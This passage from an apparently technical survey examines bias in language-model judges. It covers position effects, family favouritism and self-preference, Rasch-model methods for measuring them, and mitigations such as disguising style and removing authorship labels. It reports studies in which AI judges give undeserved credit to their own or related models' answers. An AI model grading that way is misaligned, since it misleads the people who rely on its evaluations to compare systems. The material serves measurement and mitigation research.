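Newer judges also have position effects, but not always in the same direction. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much weaker tendency, at 68 pairs against 38. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found reversal rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. They tested four judges with the source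 article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so an evaluator can't measure a judge's position effect once and apply the same correction to every prompt.

Running each contest in both orders and averaging the results cancels a pure position effect, but it also weakens any sign of family favouritism. If a judge chooses different candidates in the two orders, each candidate gets 0.5, even if the judge slightly preferred one. If a judge chooses by position in 60% of contests and gives models from its own family 10 extra percentage points of support in the rest, the average extra support over all contests is only 4 points.

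When Awuni and colleagues kept only the contests in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders, the family effect rose from 0.067 to 0.211. The larger figure isn't a better estimate of the bias, because this filter selects the contests in which the judges had the clearest preferences. It also gives Qwen's judge more influence than Gemma's, which changed its pick far more often when the order was swapped. The remaining contests are no longer balanced, so differences in candidate strength can affect the result again.

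Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem by itself. In Zarei and colleagues' study, adding an "Equal" option made judges' verdicts in the two orders disagree more in six of eight settings, often because a judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. When judges scored each criterion separately, combining the "Equal" option with a written analysis before the verdict reduced disagreement by 44–65%. But the judges then chose the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, which leaves little evidence for a test of family bias.

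### How far the result depends on the panel

Awuni and colleagues also measured how often changing the judges would change the winner, using a panel with all four families as the baseline. When one judge on a panel belonged to the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the baseline. Family bias probably accounts for only part of this, because any new set of judges brings different errors and position effects. For example, using Gemma alone changed 58.3% of outcomes, but Gemma mostly chose answers by their position.

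Most of the family effect's apparent dependence on Qwen's judge comes from candidate strength. Removing that judge lowers the effect from 0.067 to 0.037, while removing any other single judge raises it to between 0.071 and 0.091. Without Qwen's judge, only the Llama, Gemma and Yi candidates have a related judge, but the average for unrelated pairings still includes Qwen's candidate, the strongest in the study. As in the row comparison, the mistake is to compare candidates of different strength.

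The published averages allow a fairer calculation. Without Qwen's judge, the other three candidates average 0.527 from their own judges and 0.465 from unrelated ones, a difference of 0.063 before rounding. Leaving out any one of the other judges instead gives a difference of 0.059 to 0.084. The effect therefore depends less on the choice of judges than the figure of 0.037 suggests.

The estimated favouritism varies with the prompts and the size of the judges. It was 0.039 on prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and 0.077 on the other two sources. With smaller judges, it was 0.046. All the prompts were open-ended and in English, so the study doesn't cover mathematics or coding, where grades depend less on a judge's taste.

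The four families date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Ansari and colleagues provide some evidence about models from 2026. They tested two models from each of four developers, and judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so the researchers say they can't separate family bias from self-preference.

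Their two results are enough, though, to separate the average boost a judge gives its own answer (*o*) from the one it gives its relative's answer (*s*), both compared with judges from other families. The family result means (*o* + *s*)/2 = 1.27. In the main result, one of the seven other judges is a relative, so *o* − *s*/7 = 1.22. Solving gives about 1.39 positions for a judge's own answers and 1.16 for its relative's. If both published averages weight the models equally, these judges favoured their relatives almost as much as themselves. But the researchers have not completed their comparison with physicians' ratings, so some of that preference may be deserved.

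## Using many-facet Rasch models to separate quality, severity and favouritism

Comparing different judges' average scores for the same candidate can reveal favouritism, but differences in strictness, the spread of scores and the difficulty of the prompts can distort the result. Language examiners face a similar problem with human raters, each of whom usually marks only some of the essays. Many use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's 1960 model. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the candidate, the question or the judge. The model estimates all the facets together on one scale, and a researcher can add a term for favouritism.

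### From yes/no verdicts to rating scales

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer. If the probability of a pass is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, whose unit is the logit. A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1 logit and 27% is −1 logit. In its simplest form, the model is:

log-odds of a pass = θ(*n*) − δ(*i*) − α(*j*)

Here θ(*n*) is the quality of candidate *n*, δ(*i*) is the difficulty of item *i* (a prompt or a rubric criterion) and α(*j*) is the severity of judge *j*. If the candidate's quality is 1.0, the item's difficulty is 0.4 and a strict judge's severity is 0.6, the log-odds are 0 and the answer has a 50% chance of passing. If the judge is lenient, with a severity of −0.6, the log-odds are 1.2 and the chance is 77%.

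Because the model adds its terms, a judge that is one logit stricter than another is one logit stricter with every candidate and on every item. This lets us compare candidates fairly even when different judges graded them. The assumption fails when a judge shows favouritism, because it is then more lenient with some candidates than with others.

For a rating scale, the model describes each step from one score to the next:

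log(probability of score *k* / probability of score *k* − 1) = θ(*n*) − δ(*i*) − α(*j*) − τ(*k*)

The threshold τ(*k*) is the difficulty of that step. Take a three-point scale with thresholds of −1 for a score of 2 and +1 for a score of 3, and suppose the other terms add to 0.5. The log-odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are then 1.5, and those of a 3 rather than a 2 are −0.5. This gives probabilities of 12%, 55% and 33% for the three scores, and an average score of 2.21. A judge one logit stricter would give an average of 1.79. Thresholds should rise with the score. If they are out of order, the judges aren't using the categories as the designer intended.

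### Fitting the model and linking the judges

Software fits the model by searching for the values that make the observed scores most probable. With the standard method, the predicted total for each candidate, judge and item then equals the actual total. Only differences between the values affect the predictions, so researchers usually set the average severity and difficulty to zero. The model uses whatever scores exist, so a judge doesn't have to grade everything.

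Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), applied the model to a writing exam in German as a foreign language. The 18 raters were extensively trained, but their severity still spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range of the examinees' proficiency. One examinee's marks averaged 4.33, which rounds to a grade of 4. Eckes used the model to estimate that raters of average severity would have given 4.84, which rounds to 5.

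Language models also differ widely in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 12 judges on Brazilian exam essays and found that their severity differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

On a second set of essays, the judges' average scores differed by 15–33% of the score range, compared with about 1% for two trained people. Severity also changed between versions of the same judge in all five of the study's comparisons.

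Researchers can separate severity from quality only if the judges grade some of the same outputs. Suppose one judge grades only the Ash family's answers and another grades only the Birch family's. If we raise the first judge's severity by one logit and the quality of every Ash candidate by one logit, all the predicted scores stay the same. So we can't tell a strict judge with good candidates from a lenient judge with weak ones. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for Linacre's software, points out that this problem doesn't affect standard errors or fit statistics, so researchers can't use them to detect it. Two laboratories produce data like this when each publishes its own judge's scores for its own models.

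A crossed design almost always provides the necessary links. When judges share only some outputs, the number they share matters most for the estimates about the judges. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that reducing the shared set affected estimates for human raters more than those for examinees or tasks, although all were fairly robust. Estimates of favouritism probably need even more overlap, because each uses only one judge's scores for one candidate or family.

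### Consistency and reliability

The model predicts an expected score for each answer, so a researcher can check how far a judge's score departs from it. The standardised residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts. In the three-point example, the expected score is 2.21 and the standard deviation is 0.64, so a score of 1 has a standardised residual of −1.9.

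Outfit is the average of a judge's squared standardised residuals. Infit is a weighted version that is less sensitive to a few very surprising scores. Both should be close to 1, and analysts commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5. A high value means the judge is erratic, while a low value means its scores vary less than the Rasch model predicts, perhaps because it gives almost everything a 4.

Infit and outfit are not good tests for favouritism. Suppose a judge gives yes/no verdicts on a related model's answers, and each answer has a 50% chance of passing under the Rasch model. Every verdict, pass or fail, is then half a point from its expected value, so infit and outfit for those answers are exactly 1 even if the judge passes all of them.

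Separation reliability shows how well the data distinguish the members of a facet:

separation reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error / variance of the estimates)

A value near 1 for candidates means that the panel can tell them apart, but for judges it means that they clearly differ in severity, which is almost the opposite of agreement. The raters in the German exam had a value of 0.98. Even when raters agree, their marks aren't necessarily accurate. In the Council of Europe example, the two harshest raters agreed well with each other because both gave low marks.

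A panel can also make reliable distinctions that people don't share. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to 17 small open models' ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to eight people's ratings of the same summaries. Separation reliability for the summaries was 0.948 with the language models and 0.859 with the people, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Weak judges and untrained raters explain part of the disagreement. When the researchers used only the seven largest models and the three human experts, the rank correlation was 0.69.

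Cong and colleagues also examined the residuals to see which summaries remained hard to judge after the Rasch model had accounted for quality and severity. The language models had more trouble than people judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, and less trouble judging whether it was coherent. Their Rasch model has no term for particular pairings of judge and candidate, so it can't separate favouritism from other causes of these residuals.

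### Why correcting for severity isn't enough

Correcting for severity can't change the ranking of the candidates in a complete crossed design. The same judges score every candidate on the same items, so the Rasch model ranks candidates by their total raw scores, which include any undeserved points. The correction helped the German examinee only because different examinees had different raters.

Suppose that the Ash and Birch candidates are equally good, each with a quality of 0.5, and that all items have a difficulty of 0. A strict judge has a severity of 0.5 and a lenient judge has a severity of −0.5. The strict judge is related to Ash and gives it a bonus of 0.3 logits, about the size of the family effect that Awuni and colleagues found. The lenient judge is unrelated to both and fair. The pass rates are:

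| | Ash candidate | Birch candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge, related to Ash | 57% | 50% |
| Lenient judge, unrelated | 73% | 73% |

A model with only quality and severity terms correctly estimates that one judge is much stricter than the other. But because it has no favouritism term, it includes the bonus in Ash's quality, which it estimates as about 0.17 logits higher than Birch's. That is roughly half the bonus, because only one of the two judges gave it.

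The remedy is another term:

log-odds of a pass = θ(*n*) − δ(*i*) − α(*j*) + β × *R*(*j*, *n*)

*R*(*j*, *n*) is 1 if judge *j* and candidate *n* are related and 0 if they aren't, and β is the bonus a judge gives related candidates. In the example, the strict judge rates Ash 0.3 logits above Birch and the lenient judge rates them equally, so β is 0.3. This amounts to the column comparison with differences in severity removed. *R* could also be a continuous measure such as CAPA, and β would then be the extra credit for each unit of similarity.

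The same favouritism can look larger or smaller when measured in percentage points. If the lenient judge had given the 0.3-logit bonus, Ash's pass rate with that judge would have risen from 73% to 79%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points rather than 7.4.

Such a small bonus takes many verdicts to detect. With 100 independent verdicts in each of the four cells, the standard error of β would be 0.43, which is larger than the bonus. A study would need about 1,600 verdicts per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the bonus at the usual 5% significance level. With more judges and candidates, each pairing would need fewer verdicts, provided that the bonus was similar across pairings.

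If the bonus varies, a researcher can estimate a separate term for each pairing of judge and candidate family. Language testers use the term differential rater functioning when a rater's severity depends on the examinee's group. Separate terms can show which judges are responsible, but each is estimated from less data, and testing dozens of them will produce some significant results by chance.

### A bonus that every judge gives

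No term of this kind can detect a bonus that all the judges give to the same candidate. To see why, let β(*j*, *n*) be the bonus from judge *j* to candidate *n*:

log-odds of a pass = θ(*n*) − δ(*i*) − α(*j*) + β(*j*, *n*)

Now choose any number *c*, add it to the candidate's quality and subtract it from the bonus that every judge gives that candidate. The two changes cancel:

[θ(*n*) + *c*] − δ(*i*) − α(*j*) + [β(*j*, *n*) − *c*] = θ(*n*) − δ(*i*) − α(*j*) + β(*j*, *n*)

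Every predicted score stays the same, whatever the value of *c*. A good candidate with no bonus is therefore indistinguishable from a worse candidate that gets a bonus from every judge. Likewise, if a judge gives every candidate a bonus, the model will count it as leniency. The data do show whether judges differ in how they treat one candidate compared with another. With four judges and four candidates, there are 16 possible bonuses but only (4 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 9 independent differences of this kind.

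With only two judges, the estimate of 0.3 in the Ash and Birch example therefore depends on assuming that the lenient judge is fair.

If only some judges give a candidate a bonus, a fair judge can look biased against that candidate. Suppose three of four judges give Ash a bonus of 0.4 logits, the fourth gives none, and each judge's severity is already established by scores for many other candidates. If the model constrains the interactions for Ash to average zero, it will add 0.3 to Ash's quality, give each of the three biased judges an interaction of +0.1 and give the fair judge −0.3.

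Software may print an estimate even when the data contain no information about the shared bonus. Bayesian programs combine the data with a prior, an assumption made beforehand about which values are likely. Xu and colleagues show that, for a fixed trait such as length or family, a standard prior in effect assumes that the trait is unrelated to true quality. The program then treats any association between the two as bias. On one set of news summaries, people preferred longer ones, and the method found 52% of the best summaries without a correction for length but only 43% with it. A correction for family would likewise penalise a developer whose models really were better.

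To measure a shared bonus, a researcher needs information from outside the panel. One source is a set of outputs whose quality is already known, for example from human ratings. If the researcher fixes θ at these values, the bonus can no longer inflate the quality estimates. The Council of Europe chapter suggests using benchmark ratings of this kind when a whole panel may be too harsh or too lenient. But if the human raters share the judges' preferences, the quality values will again include the bonus.

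Xu and colleagues isolated length bias differently, by having judges compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same answer. The quality terms cancelled, so the remaining preference measured the bias directly. This method would work for family resemblance only if a researcher could change the resemblance without changing the quality.

### Nine models rating hate speech

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used differential rater functioning to study nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated social media comments on a survey of ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already used the survey to rate about 50,000 comments. The researchers fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values from the human ratings,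 then estimated how severe the models were.

In this study, a severe rater is less likely than other raters to call a given comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

Sachdeva and Boudol then allowed each model's severity to vary with the group that a comment targeted. Nine models and 14 groups gave 126 interactions, of which 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 13 at the 10% threshold, the loosest marked in the study. All nine models were more likely to call comments about Muslims hateful than their overall severity predicted, while most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people.

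The shared pattern for comments about Muslims was visible only because the human ratings fixed the scale. If the models' ratings had set the scale, a shift common to all nine models would have raised the comments' estimated hatefulness instead. The human raters may also have been biased, so the result doesn't establish that the models were wrong.

The researchers also fitted a model to the language models' ratings alone to check how the language models used the response categories. The thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, even though the models agreed well on the violence question. So high agreement between judges doesn't show that their rating scale works.

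This study tests the method on text that people wrote, so it isn't evidence about similarity between judges and candidates. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend Rasch models for judging the outputs of language models but don't demonstrate this use. A researcher could use the same equation and replace the targeted group with the candidate's model family.

### Studies that estimate a similarity term

Other researchers have estimated such a term in simpler models. *CAREBench* (2026) tests how safely models respond to prompts involving risks to children. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, gave 7,489 verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" on responses from those three models, Grok and Kimi. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with terms for the judge, the model that wrote the response and whether the two belonged to the same family.

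The same-family term lowered the log-odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by 0.35, which would reduce a 20% chance of failing to 15%. The only same-family pairs were models grading themselves, so the term measures self-preference rather than favouritism towards related models. The researchers concluded that it didn't substantially affect the comparison between models. That seems right for Opus, which was 0.92 logits ahead of the next model after the correction. But Gemini, Grok and Kimi were within 0.11 logits of one another, so a 0.35 bonus from one judge could change their order.

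The regression has no term for prompt difficulty, which probably makes the bonus look slightly smaller than it is. It also treats verdicts on the same response as independent, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues also estimated their self and family terms with ordered logistic regressions, which treat scores as ordered categories, as a Rasch model does. In another check, they allowed the relationship between human and judge scores to be curved, and their main conclusions didn't change.

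Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that a similarity term can also be misleading. To remove the effect of writing style, they had each of ten models make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. After adjustment for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, judges seemed to give their own selections an extra 0.18 points.

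The effect fell to 0.003 points when the researchers removed Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every criterion, at least 81% of these two judges' ratings were one of two adjacent scores. A judge that gives everything similar scores will seem to favour itself if its own work is weak, as happened with Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench.

Chae and colleagues also kept all ten judges and let the self-preference term vary between them. The average was not significant, but it varied by about 0.4 to 0.6 points between judges, so some may have favoured their own output while others marked theirs down. The result may not apply to ordinary text, where a judge can respond to familiar wording.

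### Judges that differ in consistency

The false alarm in that study comes from an assumption that the ordinary Rasch model shares: all judges respond equally strongly to differences in quality. Generalised models relax it by giving each judge a slope, *a*(*j*):

log-odds of a pass = *a*(*j*) × [θ(*n*) − δ(*i*) − α(*j*)]

Suppose a strong candidate has a quality of 1, a weak one has a quality of −1, and severity and difficulty are both 0. A sharp judge with a slope of 1 passes 73% of the strong candidate's answers and 27% of the weak one's. A blunt judge with a slope of 0.5 passes 62% and 38%. The gap between the candidates is two logits for the sharp judge and one for the blunt judge. If the weak candidate is related to the blunt judge, an ordinary Rasch model with a family term will estimate a one-logit family bonus, even though neither judge favours either candidate.

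Unequal slopes might have contributed to the CAREBench result. Opus's responses were the best and GPT-5.4's were the worst. If the Opus judge's scores rose more steeply with quality than the average judge's, and the GPT-5.4 judge's rose less steeply, each judge would seem to favour its own responses.

Supporters of the strict model insist on equal slopes because, if judges' slopes differ, the gap between two candidates depends on which judge graded them, and raw totals no longer contain all the information about quality. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that when the model fits poorly, researchers should examine the questions, the scale or the raters rather than adjust the model until it fits. This might mean dropping a judge that gives almost every answer the same score.

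Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) argue in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that it may be unrealistic to assume all raters are equally consistent. Their model gives each rater a slope and a separate bias towards each person assessed. They applied it to people's ratings of smells and to assessments of health-care professionals, but not to language-model judges. The model assumes that a rater's biases towards different people average to zero, so it can't identify a bonus that all raters share.

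Several recent statistical models for language-model judges also allow slopes to differ. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) and *Who can we trust?* (2026) do this for pairwise comparisons. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates how sharply a judge distinguishes quality under different versions of a prompt, such as one with typos. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives each judge its own slope and amount of random error.

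Without a reference score, however, these models measure a judge's sharpness by comparing the judge with the panel. If three related judges favour one style and a fourth doesn't, the estimated ranking will mostly reflect the three. The fourth will seem insensitive to quality, and a method that weights judges by their slopes will give it less influence. *Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* warns that a slope doesn't measure objective correctness.

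It makes sense to test for favouritism by fitting the model both with and without a separate slope for each judge. If the family term disappears when the slopes can differ, it was probably caused by judges that distinguish poorly between good and bad answers. Using the slopes to weight the judges is riskier, because it can strengthen a bias that most of the panel shares.

### Judges with shared errors

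Allowing slopes to differ doesn't make the judges independent. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater in the model as an independent expert. Once the model has accounted for quality, difficulty and severity, one judge's error should not help predict another's. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them may provide much less information than the same number of independent judges.

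If *m* judges' errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the errors of 17 judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the effective number of independent judges is 17/(1 + 16 × 0.4), or about 2.3. A Rasch model that treated all 17 as independent would give standard errors 2.7 times too small and overstate the separation reliability. Chen found correlations of about 0.4 between models' errors on a hard multiple-choice test, but errors in grading essays may be more or less correlated.

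Researchers can look for shared errors by correlating different judges' residuals on the same answers. For this check, the model needs a quality term for every answer, like the one Cong and colleagues used for every summary. If it has only one per candidate, the judges' residuals will be correlated whenever they all mark down the same real mistake. When each answer has its own term, related judges whose residuals rise and fall together probably share a reaction that the rest of the panel doesn't. An error that the whole panel shares won't appear in the residuals, because the model treats it as part of the answer's quality.

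## Why judges favour similar models, and changing what the judge sees

A statistical model can estimate how much extra credit a judge gives a similar candidate, but it can't show why. The cause matters because a remedy for one may leave others in place. The table lists five proposed causes and an experiment that could test each one.

| Proposed cause | Experiment | Expected result if the cause matters |
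|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises its own writing | Train the judge to recognise its writing better or worse | Favouritism rises or falls with recognition |
| The judge rewards familiar text | Change how predictable a text is to the judge, but not its quality | The judge prefers the more predictable version |
| The judge rewards its own style | Reword the answer | The extra credit shrinks |
| The judge shares the candidate's beliefs | Keep the style but change the answer's conclusion | The judge follows the conclusion |
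| The judge is told who wrote the answer | Put different labels on the same answer | The score follows the label |

Most experiments so far concern self-preference. Some of its causes could also produce favouritism towards similar models, but there is much less direct evidence for that.

### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary alongside one by a person or another model, without saying who wrote which. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Across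 the trained models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers took as evidence that the training procedure hadn't created the relationship. But it also means that recognition and preference can move together without training on recognition, perhaps because something else, such as confidence, drives both. Training on recognition made the judges more confident, and both measures average the probability that a judge gives its own summary, so more extreme probabilities could push both away from 50%. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal explanation but don't fully validate it. They also had no independent measure of quality, so some of the judges' preference for their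 own summaries may have been justified.

Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the news-summary test with substitute answers and found no excess self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, although the substitutes may have been better summaries.

Pombal and colleagues found a link between self-recognition and self-preference in code. They asked nine open models whether they had written each output, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for outputs that the models did and didn't recognise as their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for recognised outputs and 0.72 for the rest. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and negligible on IFEval (1.16 against 1.09). However, recognition may not cause the bias, since a judge that rates a program as correct could be more likely to say that it wrote the program.

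Recognition would explain family bias only if a judge mistook text from related models for its own. GPT-4 should then have been less accurate at distinguishing its summaries from GPT-3.5's than from Llama 2's, but Panickssery and colleagues found that it wasn't. This is evidence against this explanation, though it comes from one judge and one task.

### Familiar text

A judge could also favour an answer because the text is predictable to that judge, whoever wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. They calculated each judge's perplexity on both answers, grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer. Four of the six judges in the main analysis favoured low-perplexity (more predictable)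 answers more strongly than people did, as did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

Most of the judges responded to low perplexity about as strongly in other models' answers as in their own. Of these findings, this is the most useful for explaining why judges favour similar models, because a related model's text should also be predictable to the judge. It fits Awuni and colleagues' finding that predictability statistically accounted for 61% of the family coefficient.

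The evidence is still only a correlation. Longer answers often have lower perplexity, because the early words help to predict the later ones, so a preference for length could produce part of the pattern. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference in their study. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers and only 42.5% of the votes against them. This gap may exaggerate its bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so if some voters picked the worse answer by mistake, most of those mistakes would have been votes against GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 would have been right to disagree with them.

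Pombal and colleagues tried to control roughly for familiarity by sorting outputs into quarters by perplexity. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge should treat its own and other models' outputs alike when they are equally predictable. In the most predictable quarter of the code, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). Something else may therefore contribute, although a judge's own code could still be more predictable than other code in the same quarter. The estimates for the less predictable quarters were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

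Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as the explanation because judges in their story-element test showed no self-preference on average after the adjustments described earlier. The models' preferences were distinct enough for a simple classifier to identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, yet judges didn't systematically favour selections that matched their own preferences. However, the story elements were sentences that someone else had written, so the experiment tested the effect of familiar content but not of familiar wording, which has a large effect on perplexity.

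### Disguising style

If a judge responds to wording, changing a few words should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Each model chose an option and gave a reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's, and the paper focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right.

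Researchers had a separate model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, which made judges more likely to choose the correct answer when their own was wrong. Mistral Small 24B's accuracy on these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and GLM-4.5-Air's from 60.6% to 63.9%. The change could also have lowered accuracy in cases where the judge's own answer was right. With those cases included, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, with the largest drop, 2.8 percentage points, for DeepSeek-V3.

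The synonyms didn't seem to make the answers worse, since human raters who compared 500 answers before and after the change showed no detectable preference. The same changes had much less effect on a judge when both answers came from other models, so the judges were responding to something specific to their own text. They may not have been recognising it as their own, because Mistral Small's overall rate of recognising its own answers fell only from 8.3% to 7.1%, which seems too little to explain a gain of almost seven points in accuracy.

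Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. This put both answers in the judge's own words, which should have eliminated any bias based on style. Instead, judges chose their own wrong answers more often and became better at identifying which answer was originally theirs. The researchers conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judges relied on which one they agreed with. If so, agreeing with an answer can lead a judge to recognise it as its own, and the 0.63 correlation the researchers found between recognition and self-preference doesn't show that recognition causes self-preference.

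Another possible explanation is that a judge that has misunderstood a story weakens the correct answer when paraphrasing it. The human raters' verdict on synonym replacement doesn't rule this out, because a full paraphrase changes much more than two words.

To test whether style can outweigh belief, the researchers had the judge write an argument for the other model's answer, which was correct, and had the other model write one for the judge's answer, which was wrong. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer, even though it contradicted their original one. This suggests that style can outweigh belief. But a strong model may also write a more convincing argument, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of style from that of argument quality.

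Paraphrasing is riskier when the judge is supposed to grade style as well as content, because a rewritten essay no longer shows how well the candidate writes. In a medical answer, changing "may" to "will" can make a careful statement false. A rewriting model might also tidy up a weak answer and drop a useful detail from a strong one, which would hide a real difference between the candidates.

Code is easier to disguise safely because tests can show whether a rewritten program still works. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model restyle programs written by two Llama judges, and discarded the 2% whose output changed. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with GPT-4o's correct ones, its accuracy rose from 39% to 50% after the restyling, while Llama 3.1 70B's stayed at 37%. These tests can't show whether a program has become harder to read, so the method would be unsuitable for grading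 readability.

The synonym and code experiments changed only the judge's own answer. To reduce favouritism towards similar models, a developer would have to disguise those models' answers too, and in practice probably every candidate's. Mahbub and Feng didn't test disguising both answers in a pair.

### Authorship labels

Telling a judge who wrote something can bias it even when the text stays the same. For each of ten judges, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs of story-element selections, one by the judge and one by another model. The judge had given both selections in a pair similar scores without labels. It then scored every selection twice on a 7-point scale, once labelled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model". They repeated each scoring three times.

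Judges scored selections an average of 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. The selection's true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label.

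The researchers also tested full-length research proposals, after using one model to make the writing style more uniform. The "own" label had a smaller effect here, adding about 0.2 points to the overall score on a 10-point scale. It raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

The labels changed while the selections didn't, so this is strong evidence that labels affect scores. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier swapped labels on news summaries, with less consistent results. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences on one set of articles but not clearly on the other, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect on either.

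Developers should remove authorship labels, which is easy and doesn't alter the answer. But this can't remove bias that arises without labels, and most of the self-preference experiments already hide which model wrote each answer. A judge will still tend to accept a mistake that it shares with a related candidate, and a judge that favours a particular kind of opening will give higher scores to answers that use it, whichever model wrote them.

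The labels also didn't test whether judges favour related models, because "another language model" could mean one from the same family or a competing developer's. Adding a label such as "a model from your own family" would show whether the relationship itself affects judges' decisions.

### Simpler verdicts and reasoning first

Another approach changes the grading task rather than the answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked judges to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of naming an overall winner. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins the comparison. The aim is to stop one familiar feature, such as formatting, from deciding the verdict.

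They first measured self-preference on 100 open-ended prompts, using only pairs of answers whose scores from two other models differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. For each judge, they calculated how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Of the 20 models tested, eight significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others.

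Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% when four judges that favoured themselves used the five-part verdict. Much of this came from LongCat, where it fell by 69.9%. The average drop for the other three was about 10–19%, depending on how the 31.5% average was calculated.

Some of the reduction could also come from the bias measure, which counts only choices that stay the same in both orders. If the new prompt made 30% of LongCat's consistent choices depend on the order, its two rates would fall to 51.9% and 30.4%, and its measured self-preference would drop from 30.7 to 21.5 points without any change in favouritism. A fair comparison would therefore also report how often each judge's choice changes with the order.

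Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers, but they don't give a figure for each judge. The answers in those comparisons differed by at least 2.5 points out of 10, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy fell on closer comparisons. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't separate self-preference from family bias.

Asking judges narrower questions doesn't always reduce bias. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges considered one criterion at a time than when they considered all of them together. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away its own failure. The wording of the criteria may also matter, since on HealthBench, criteria that described a fault increased self-preference slightly more than criteria that described a merit.

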